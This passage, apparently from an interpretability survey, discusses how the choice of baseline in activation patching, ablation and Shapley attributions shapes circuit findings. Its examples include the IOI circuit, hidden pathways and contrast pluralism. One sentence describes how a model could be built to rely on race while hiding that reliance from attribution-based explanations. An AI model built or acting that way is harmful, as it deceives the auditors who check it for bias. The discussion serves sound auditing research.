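| Mary and John … John | Mary | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Nora and Gary … Gary | Nora | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

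"Swapping the two names" could describe three of these rows. The most surprising result comes from swapping only the first two names. The right answer to the altered prompt is still "Mary", yet copying the four heads' outputs from it into the original prompt makes the model favour "John". John's first mention is the second name in the altered prompt, so the heads' outputs mark the second position as the one to avoid. In the original prompt, Mary is in that position. The position hypothesis predicts this result, which we could not have found by comparing the two prompts' ordinary answers.

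Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the unaltered logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The heads that feed the S-inhibition heads seem to carry almost only position information. Patching them from prompts with a reversed position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while patching them from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8%.

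Using three new names, as in the ABC prompts, removes both the original names and the repetition, and keeps only the rest of the sentence the same. This change is too broad to separate the name signal from the position signal, but it is useful for finding the heads. Wang and colleagues combined it with path patching, which copies a head's altered output only along chosen routes to later components while holding the other heads at their original values. They found three main copying heads, two heads that oppose them, and the four S-inhibition heads.

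Wang and colleagues changed the sentence frame by lengthening the opening, but kept the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Copying the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these prompts changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore do not depend on how far into the prompt the names occur, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the heads mostly encode the distance between the two mentions.

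A larger change of frame is harder to interpret. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and Rohr, 2026) traced the circuit for each IOI prompt separately, without patching. The circuits clustered by prompt structure, and the heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Patching between prompts with different structures could therefore mix parts of two mechanisms instead of changing one input to a single mechanism.

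These results also show that the question "Why Mary rather than John?" does not determine a single baseline, because two of the altered prompts have "John" as their right answer. The four heads have an effect of 3.55 − 1.77 = 1.78 when the altered prompt exchanges the names everywhere, and an effect almost four times as large, 3.55 + 3.16 = 6.71, when it makes Mary the giver.

### Noising and denoising

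Even after choosing both prompts, a researcher can combine them in two ways. Noising starts from the original prompt and inserts an activation from the altered one, to find out what breaks the behaviour. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and inserts an activation from the original, to find out what restores it. Despite the names, neither needs random noise. If M measures the behaviour, for example by the logit difference, the two effects are

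noising: M(x) − M(x; do(A = A(x′)))

denoising: M(x′; do(A = A(x))) − M(x′)

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not symmetric, and illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose components A and B are both on for the original prompt, where the output is 1, and both off for the altered prompt, where the output is 0. The table also includes a plain sum.

| How the output depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
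|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when a backup head can replace another. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which analyses circuits in terms of these gates, reports that most work on finding circuits uses noising. That work therefore tends to miss components that can substitute for one another.

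Averaging the two effects would hide this difference. Shapley values do that here, giving A and B half the credit each in all three cases.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. If the altered prompts consist of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' vectors are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its original value reflects both words and is enough to restore the answer, while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

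Newcomers can easily misinterpret a denoising patch that leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for people without technical training, uses denoising to insert activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". It interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. That interpretation would be wrong in the Nobel example, because the head carries "Nobel" but cannot produce the answer by itself.

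The distinction also matters to users. A rejected loan applicant might want to know which facts the rejection depended on, or which single change would have reversed it. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models (networks that score answers, often to train other models). Each item in its data pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred one, which supplies the alternative. The library uses noising by default to find the components that must stay intact for the preference to hold, and recommends denoising to find those that can flip the preference alone.

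Noising and denoising differ because the rest of the network is in a different state. Whether that matters for a given pair of heads is something researchers can measure. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that researchers often measure a head's effect once and then assume that it stays the same when an earlier head changes. Suppose the earlier head can output a or a′, the later head can output b or b′, and R is the resulting logit difference. The assumption is that this quantity is close to zero:

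[R(a′, b) − R(a′, b′)] − [R(a, b) − R(a, b′)]

Patching one head at a time gives only the second bracket. When the researcher changes the earlier head, the later one responds, so the network generally reaches neither of the states in the first bracket. Kadu and colleagues added the two missing runs for an S-inhibition head and a copying head in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the change met their criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates.

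Kadu and colleagues still call the finding exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The finding also applies to a copying head whose output the researcher has fixed, so it is consistent with the position experiments, which show that the S-inhibition head has a large influence on what the copying head outputs.

### Letting the user choose

A legal rule determines which alternative a court considers, as in Schaffer's example of the napping lifeguard. Users of a network have no such rule. The fullest arguments for letting them choose their own alternative come from research on input features such as income or age.

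Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, noticed that methods based on Shapley values gave different attributions for the same prediction even when computed exactly. They traced much of the difference to the reference inputs that supply the values of "absent" features. They also proved that, for a broad family of these methods, the attribution relative to a set of references is the average of the attributions relative to each one. Anyone who uses one of these methods is therefore asking a contrastive question, whether or not they realise it. Merrick and Taly concluded that the references must be "consciously chosen by the explainee".

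They base this on norm theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller of how people compare what happened with the alternatives. People explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with outcomes they consider normal, which can vary with the context and the person. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class.

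In one case study, Merrick and Taly examined a model that gave a high-income loan applicant a default risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. They calculated attributions relative to all applicants and then relative to accepted ones.

| Feature | Relative to all applicants | Relative to accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
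| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The second column is more useful to someone who wants to know why the lender turned them down and not others. Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both columns, but in the second, three features that seemed irrelevant in the first make up about a third of the total.

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, goes further and ties the references to what the user believes and wants. Watson argues that no single explanation is best for everyone, but that some explanations are better than others. The user specifies the outcomes to compare with, the features to hold fixed and how the other features may vary. Watson considers three common reference distributions and says that none is generally better, because each is "the right answer to a different question".

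In one example, two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and the same poor prognosis for diabetes. They differ only in their preferences. Bert would accept a low-fat diet but not a low-carbohydrate one, and Ernie the reverse, so Watson's method compares them with different groups of patients. Although the model and input are the same, body mass index gets an attribution of 94.9 for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, while blood pressure gets 29.2 for Bert and 66.9 for Ernie.

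Watson proves that this is the only method that satisfies both the standard requirements for Shapley values and a new requirement that the references maximise the user's expected reward. The proof gives a baseline the modest kind of privilege, because it takes the user's aims and beliefs as given.

The reward requirement is more questionable than the general idea. In another of Watson's examples, a young defendant is considering whether to sue the makers of a risk-scoring tool. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is racially biased and −1 if it is not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If an explanation leads the defendant to assign a probability p to bias, suing has an expected value of

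5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

An explanation that leaves p, the defendant's confidence in bias, at 0.5 gives an expected reward of 2, and one that raises it to 0.8 gives 3.8. Suing is the better choice in both cases. Watson prefers the references that give the higher reward, but it is higher only because the defendant has become more confident of bias, so references that exaggerated the bias would raise it further.

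Watson anticipates a charge of confirmation bias and replies that sometimes no data will fit the user's specification, that small samples will give unstable results, and that people who state their choices openly can check one another's. The first two replies are little help to the defendant, since 356 people in the data fitted the specification. It would be safer to choose the references because they match the question, and to choose them before seeing the attributions.

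The same reasoning can apply to internal components if the user's alternative can be written as a prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) comes closer to the questions users ask by searching for the circuit behind a model's response to a single query, whereas most circuit research studies a whole task such as IOI. But someone still has to supply an alternative to that query.

### Behaviours with no matching prompt

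Paired prompts work best when the two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few of them. Li and Janson give simple examples where this is impossible. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so patching by position gives "city" the activation from "a". Reversing the order of two directions changes the words at many positions. A misspelling can split one word into several tokens.

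These cases include negation, one of the most natural alternatives a person could name. Li and Janson also expect interpretability researchers to start making broader claims, for example that certain components play no part in arithmetic or grammar, but no single altered prompt represents the absence of grammar.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) partly solves the problem of comparing prompts of different lengths by keeping the model's response fixed and matching activations by their position in the response. Patching two groups of influential tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference between the output distributions in a Gemma model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model. The rest presumably depends on tokens outside those groups, although imperfect matching could also reduce the recovery.

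*reward-lens* suggests zero ablation when no pair is available, but acknowledges that this creates unfamiliar states. Li and Janson use a single optimal constant for all token positions, which removes the need for matching. However, both methods measure what happens when a component is absent or uninformative, which is not what the person who asked about "not" wanted to know.

### Alternatives that hide the cause

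A paired prompt shares most of its content with the original, and patching between the two can't detect the role of anything they share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country. This suits a user asking why the model answered "Germany" rather than "America", but a user asking why it named a country at all needs a different pair.

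Users may not know which of these questions to ask. Watson mentions an applicant who wants to be compared only with people of similar age and income, and notes that this effectively sets the attributions for age and income to zero. Suppose a bank's model penalises everyone from a certain neighbourhood, and a rejected applicant asks to be compared with neighbours who were approved. The neighbourhood will get no attribution. The explanation will be correct for the requested comparison, but it will hide the neighbourhood penalty, which the applicant would most want to know about.

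Internal components raise the same difficulty, because a sensible choice of alternative can depend on how the network works. To investigate why a model answered B rather than C to a multiple-choice question, someone could swap the two letters in the prompt or the two answers beside them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* trained simple classifiers to read the model's choice from its activations. The classifiers could identify the chosen answer's position in the list soon after the last option, but could identify its letter only shortly before the model responded. Swapping the letters would therefore be a poor way to find the components that evaluate the answers, but predicting this would require knowing that the model selects an answer before it selects the letter.

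One remedy is to try many alternatives before choosing. Merrick and Taly did this for a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The time of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals across all the alternatives, because positive and negative contributions almost cancelled. Yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. They then sorted the alternatives into five groups with similar attributions. The time of day contributed 140 rentals relative to a group that averaged 28, and −247 relative to a group that averaged 375.

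Averaging over altered prompts could hide an attention head's effect in the same way, if the head supports "Mary" relative to some alternatives and opposes it relative to others. Grouping the results would reveal such a head even if the user doesn't know the relevant alternative in advance, though the researcher must still decide which prompts to try.

### When users name different alternatives

Two people who choose different pairs may still find much the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for the circuit that ESM-3, a protein language model, uses to recognise repeated stretches in a sequence. It compared several ways of altering the sequence, including permutation. The resulting circuits shared a core of components, though some alterations gave larger circuits. The paper concludes that the choice of alteration affects a circuit's compactness more than the underlying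 mechanism.

This counts against the strongest form of relativity, in which every change of alternative would give an unrelated explanation. But the same components can matter under different alternatives and still matter by different amounts. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer whether the altered prompt exchanges the names everywhere or changes the giver, but their effect is 1.78 in one case and 6.71 in the other. Each figure is correct for its own pair of prompts, and neither is a better estimate of some further quantity. Two users who stated their pairs in full would therefore have no remaining disagreement about the network.

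With paired prompts, the choice of baseline therefore depends on the question being asked. Once someone has specified both prompts, the direction of patching and the measure, A(x′) is the correct replacement value, and using zero or a mean would address a different question. Heimersheim and Nanda go further and recommend patching over ablation in most situations. That is reasonable advice for tracing a particular behaviour, but it sets a default method without setting a default baseline, because researchers must still choose the altered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of prompts.

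Researchers on a shared project sometimes need to use the same altered prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed these for each item in *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods. They point out that replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. Their score compares the logits of the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, so the pair also determines the alternative output. Fixing the pairs lets researchers compare methods fairly, but a method that does well on them could do worse on the pair a particular user has in mind.

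## Whether the replaced state must be one the network could reach

Several objections to particular baselines assume that an intervention should leave the network in a state it could reach on some input. On this basis, Chan and colleagues object to zeros and means, and Zhang and Nanda object to noise. If the assumption is right, it might determine a baseline regardless of the researcher's question.

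### Natural values and natural combinations

A value is natural for a component if some input from the reference distribution produces it. A combination of values is natural if a single input produces all of them. In the readout (a − w)², where w is a copy of a and both are 4 or 6, the only natural combinations are (4, 4) and (6, 6). Setting a to 6 while w is 4 uses two natural values, but no input produces the pair.

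The researcher has to decide how much of the network the combination includes. If it includes everything upstream of the component, only the component's original value is natural, as with conditional resampling. At the opposite extreme, the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, with its values on another prompt of the same length. The rest of the run is then identical to a run on that prompt, so everything downstream is natural, but the experiment doesn't isolate any component. Any intervention that does isolate a component falls between these extremes and creates an unnatural combination somewhere.

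Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an altered state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that inputs of the intended class produce. Under this definition, even an ordinary singular state counts as divergent if the intervention was meant to turn "singular" into "plural". Researchers see only a sample of the natural states, so they also have to decide how close to the sample an altered state must be.

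### Copying one coordinate

Replacing part of an activation can produce an unnatural state even when both the original and the source are natural. Grant and colleagues prove this for an activation with two coordinates whose natural states fill a disc of radius r:

1. Measure the coordinates from the centre of the disc. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, so both are natural.
2. Copy the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r). The result is (r, r).
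3. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = √2 × r, or about 1.41r, which is outside the disc.

These two points are the worst case. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc and both points are picked at random, the proportion of patches that land outside it is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

By the general theorem, copying coordinates is always safe only if every combination of their natural values is also natural. If the set of natural activations is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Turning the box by 45 degrees makes patching unsafe, so the result depends on how the researcher divides an activation into components. Under the theorem, even a rare combination counts as natural if some input can produce it.

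Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones in Llama-based models. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation, and another rebuilds the activation with a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction in activation space so that swapping the value along it changes the answer as intended. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples are from each other.

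### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not change the layer's output, however unnatural h + v is. Similarly, a layer that depends only on the sign of a number gives the same output for 2 and 200.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output. In their example, a network has three ReLU neurons and classifies an input as A if the sum of the neurons' outputs is positive. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages.

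| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both altered states give the answer "A". The first works through neuron 3, which no natural state activates, so its success is no evidence about how the network normally recognises A. The second works through neuron 1, which the network also uses for a natural A state.

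One proposed safeguard is to move the altered state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. This removes the false success, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused the false success. However, the nearest such point is the plain average in the last row, which the network does not classify as A. Moving the other altered state to the same point also removes its success, even though that success came through neuron 1, so the safeguard fails to separate the two cases. An average of natural states can be unnatural. For example, if a component outputs only 4 or 6, it never outputs their average, 5.

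Some damage appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives class A when a context signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. On natural inputs, a signal below 1 never gives class C. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the change.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. Adding a vector that W maps to zero leaves W's output unchanged but still changes individual products of weights and activations, so it could mislead someone studying those products. Someone who wants to prove that a direction has no effect on the next layer has to move the activation along it, which may require an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter. An engineer who plans to delete a layer needs to measure the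 consequences of the deletion, including the response of any hidden pathway.

### An earlier dispute

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a hidden pathway of this kind. Its smallest example turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero on real inputs. If a researcher swaps in activations from another input, x′, along the diagonal between the first two values, the hidden state becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output becomes x′. Swapping the third value, which normally carries the signal, gives the same output.

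They found a similar direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Swapping the activation along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, whereas swapping the MLP's whole activation increased the difference by 8%. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion" and described such cases as facts about the geometry of activations. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In the small example, even the third value fails this test, keeping only 20% of its effect. In GPT-2, the swap changed the model's answer on only about 4% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a failure to find anything.

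Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the hidden values of the small network swaps the genuine and illusory directions. They argued that this reply is harder to make for a real transformer, where the rotation would have to mix different components. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew for certain which interventions in a real model succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

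### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, and the 1.4B and 6.9B versions of Pythia. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, or "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king". Each pathway had a threshold above the strongest signal it received on any test prompt, so it fired only when an intervention pushed the network beyond its usual range.

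Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer flipped back when they switched the pathways off. They then tested whether detectors could pick these cases out from all the successes. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

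The first three detectors in the table measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. The other two force later neurons back to values typical of natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much support for the answer disappears. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks.

| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway hidden in a combination |
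|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states (local PCA) | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the natural states' spread | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Support lost when each later neuron stays in its natural range | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Support lost when later neurons also move towards natural combinations | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

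On the pronoun task, the first two detectors scored below chance for every model, between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Their design may have contributed, because they made the pathways strong enough that a modest overshoot would change the logit difference by about 3.

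The last column shows why natural values for individual neurons are not enough. There, the pathway acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unnatural. Checking neurons one at a time often missed it. Moving the neurons towards natural combinations helped in most tests on the larger models, but no detector was reliable on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task.

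Training an intervention made the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, and in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task, those pathways supplied more than half of the support for the answer. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. These results add to the worry that searching for optimal constants could switch on an unused mechanism.

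To test whether this happens in ordinary models, Liu and Chen repeated the interventions without planting anything. They kept later neurons in their natural ranges and counted the successes that lost more support than a typical natural answer has. For standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

The exceptions came from a restricted form of DAS, which had to avoid the main directions of natural variation and the direction that ordinary DAS finds. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on verbs and 10 of its 71 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B depended on unusual downstream activity. All of these cases occurred at the final token. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes depended on such activity, although the restricted method worked on 24% to 33% of examples. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody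 knows the true mechanism and because later layers may have compensated when neurons were forced back into range.

The check behind the low figures for standard interventions also has limits. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons took unnatural values, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. It covered only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss pathways through attention heads or at other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer after the intervention. The natural ranges came from the same templated prompts as the interventions.

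The standard interventions were whole-activation swaps, additions of class differences and versions of DAS, each at a single site. They did not include zero ablation, mean ablation or circuit experiments that replace most of the network. The results are therefore reassuring about paired prompts on these tasks, but they do not compare the main baselines.

### True to the model or true to the data

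Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have had a similar dispute about input features. To calculate a feature's Shapley value, they need the model's average output when only some features are known. They can draw the missing features independently of the known ones, which may create impossible inputs, or conditionally on them, which keeps the inputs realistic. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that methods with the same name differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context.

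*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for drawing replaced inputs independently of the inputs that are kept. Suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data, and outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Conditional draws give each input a credit of 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the other. Independent draws give the first input a credit of 0.5 and the second 0.

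The second answer requires running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). Janzing and colleagues defend this by distinguishing the features of real people or objects from the numbers fed into the algorithm. A researcher can change one number and leave the others alone, however the real features are related.

By contrast, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that unrealistic inputs can give incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how someone could hide this dependence deliberately. A model might rely entirely on race for real applicants but behave differently on impossible ones, so that explanations based on independently drawn feature values assign race no importance.

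Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. With conditional draws, the index still received some credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. That credit would be a mistake in an account of the model's calculation, but it could help an auditor find a proxy for a feature the developers had deliberately left out.

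"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses loan applications to make the case for being true to the model. It ranked each applicant's features and reset the highest-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell faster with the ranking from independent draws than with the ranking from conditional draws. This was almost bound to happen, because in the paper's linear model, the credit a feature gets from independent draws is exactly how much resetting it lowers the log odds.

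To test whether explanations were true to the data, researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When the model used only a few genes, conditional draws recovered more of the 40 than independent draws did. But independent draws did about as well when the model spread its weights over correlated genes, so researchers can sometimes build realism into the model rather than into the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calculates and compares both kinds of value.

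The same distinction applies inside a network. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, but later layers read only the first. Conditional draws would give the unread neuron half the credit, which is wrong if the question is which neuron the later layers use. Setting each neuron separately gives the right answer, even though it gives the two neurons different values.

In the readout (a − w)², what the function uses differs from what matters in practice. On natural inputs, the output is always 0, so the difference between 4 and 6 never affects it. Setting a without changing w shows that the function does use a, which is consistent with the result on natural inputs.

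Chen and colleagues observe that the two approaches agree when features are independent, and they suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors. The equivalent inside a network would be components whose values can occur in every combination. Changing one such component to another of its natural values would never create an unnatural combination, as with the box whose sides follow the axes.

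### What naturalness excludes

Requiring natural values does narrow the choice of baseline. For a component that outputs only 4 or 6, it excludes zero, the mean and almost all added noise. The remaining baselines still give different effects, measured as before by the average squared change in the readout:

| Replacement | Effect on a − 5 | Effect on (a − w)² |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Always 6 | 2 | 8 |
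| Resample | 2 | 8 |
| Swap 4 and 6 | 4 | 16 |

Requiring natural combinations of a and w as well would exclude all four replacements for the second readout, because each sometimes makes a and w disagree. Only the original value would remain, and substituting it has no effect. Naturalness therefore excludes some baselines but does not select one.

Even which baselines are ruled out depends on the claim being tested. If a researcher claims that a network normally uses a certain mechanism, an unnatural state is a reason to check its downstream effects, but it does not by itself refute the claim. Distance from natural states is also too unreliable to rank baselines by how misleading they are.

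Using only natural replacement states can fail to reveal what a network depends on. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B barely vary, so replacing them with other natural values should change very little. Setting them to zero, an unnatural value, showed that the model cannot function without them.

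## Contrast pluralism: every effect relative to a stated alternative

The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B seem unimportant when replaced with other natural values but indispensable when replaced with zeros. A contrast pluralist accepts both results because they compare the same activations with different alternatives. On this view, a component's effect is always relative to a stated alternative, and several alternatives are legitimate.

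The strong form of the view is that no baseline is ever better than another. The modest form is that some baselines are better than others once researchers say what they want to know, because only some give the answer.

The strong form of contrast pluralism is hard to believe. Suppose an engineer plans to delete the massive activations and tests the plan with mean ablation. The test will show almost no harm, but the deletion will ruin the model. Zero is plainly the better baseline for that decision, because deleting the activations sets them to zero.

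*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives a less extreme example. It compared circuits' faithfulness scores with how well models performed after compression. Ablation-based scores predicted how much performance survived quantisation, which keeps every component but stores its numbers less precisely. This is apparently because an ablation resembles rounding error more than a patch from another prompt does. Patching-based scores were a poor guide to performance after pruning, which deletes components. Their correlation with the remaining performance changed sign between tasks and was significantly negative in the clearest case.

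### The argument in premises

The case for pluralism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The effect of a component's value is a difference between two outputs, R(A(x)) − R(a*), where R is the response function.
2. Of the two values being compared, the network and the input fix only the actual one, A(x).
3. No rule for choosing the other value, a*, passes every reasonable test for every question.
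4. A component therefore has an effect only relative to an alternative, which someone has to state.

The argument needs the third premise because someone could accept the first two and still propose a universal rule, such as always using the mean. This premise is supported by cases where the requirements conflict, as they do for the component that outputs 4 for a singular subject and 6 for a plural one.

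The conclusion supports only the modest form of contrast pluralism. Even if no single baseline suits every question, some may suit a given question better than others.

### One circuit, many scores

Much of the evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who reviewed seven circuit studies and found no two with the same experimental design. They then used different designs to retest the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%.

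| Change to the test | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging them | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

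Some combinations put the score above 100%, and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to a different one.

The first row matters because the original test left intact some connections that the proposed circuit did not include. If two heads belonged to the circuit, any signal between them kept its real value. Variengien, who co-wrote the original IOI study, suspects that this is one reason causal scrubbing did not reproduce the 87%. Variengien's other reason is that resampling does more damage than averaging in this case.

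Only two rows of the table concern the replacement value. The rest concern what to ablate, which prompts to use and how to average, so the retest is better evidence that the whole design matters than that the baseline matters. Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between using means and using resampled values only when they ablated whole heads.

Another test by Miller and colleagues isolates the baseline more clearly. Pythia-2.8B had to name the sport of a well-known football, baseball or basketball player. When they replaced everything in the model with means, which removed the answer, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as guessing would. When they replaced everything with activations from a prompt about another player, it was never right, because that player always had a different sport and the activations supplied that wrong answer. If they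 had drawn players at random, some would have shared the original player's sport, and accuracy would have risen above zero.

Differences like these do not prove pluralism, because a defender of one baseline can say that the other baselines give wrong results.

### A network with a known program

To answer that reply, researchers need a network whose workings are known. Tracr builds such networks by compiling a program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One of its programs, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of characters so far that are x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

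The first layer's MLP marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks over the characters so far. To find those characters, the head uses their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. Whether that connection belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement rule:

- Zero ablation erases the positions, so the head can no longer average over the right characters. The connection belongs to the circuit.
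- Resampling takes the connection's value from another string, in which the first character is still first and the second still second. The output does not change, so the connection does not belong.

Conmy and colleagues had used this network in 2023 to test three circuit-search algorithms. They defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too, all three recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a program that reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components, which may have caused part of the improvement over the original study.

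They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". The circuit has to compute both positions and proportions under zero ablation, but only proportions under resampling.

Someone might object that the program uses the positions whatever test anyone runs, and that resampling fails to detect this. A pluralist can agree that the program uses them. But because the positions are the same for every string, they can't explain why the network gives different outputs for y, x, z, x, w and z, w, w, y, x, though they do help explain why it outputs proportions at all. Since the program is known, the only open question is which of these two facts the circuit should explain.

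Trained networks show a similar pattern, though there is no known program to check them against. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) searched for circuits that edit strings of symbols, using both zeros and means as baselines. For each operation, the two baselines gave circuits of similar size, but not always with the same components. The differences were significant for operations on a single string.

### Whether a clear question has one correct ablation

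In an online summary of their paper, Miller and colleagues wrote that the correct circuit for a set of prompts "is undefined". A reader replied that any clear enough question has a correct kind of ablation, and gave the example that zero ablation is the right choice for learning how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. One of the paper's authors agreed and said this was the point they had been trying to make.

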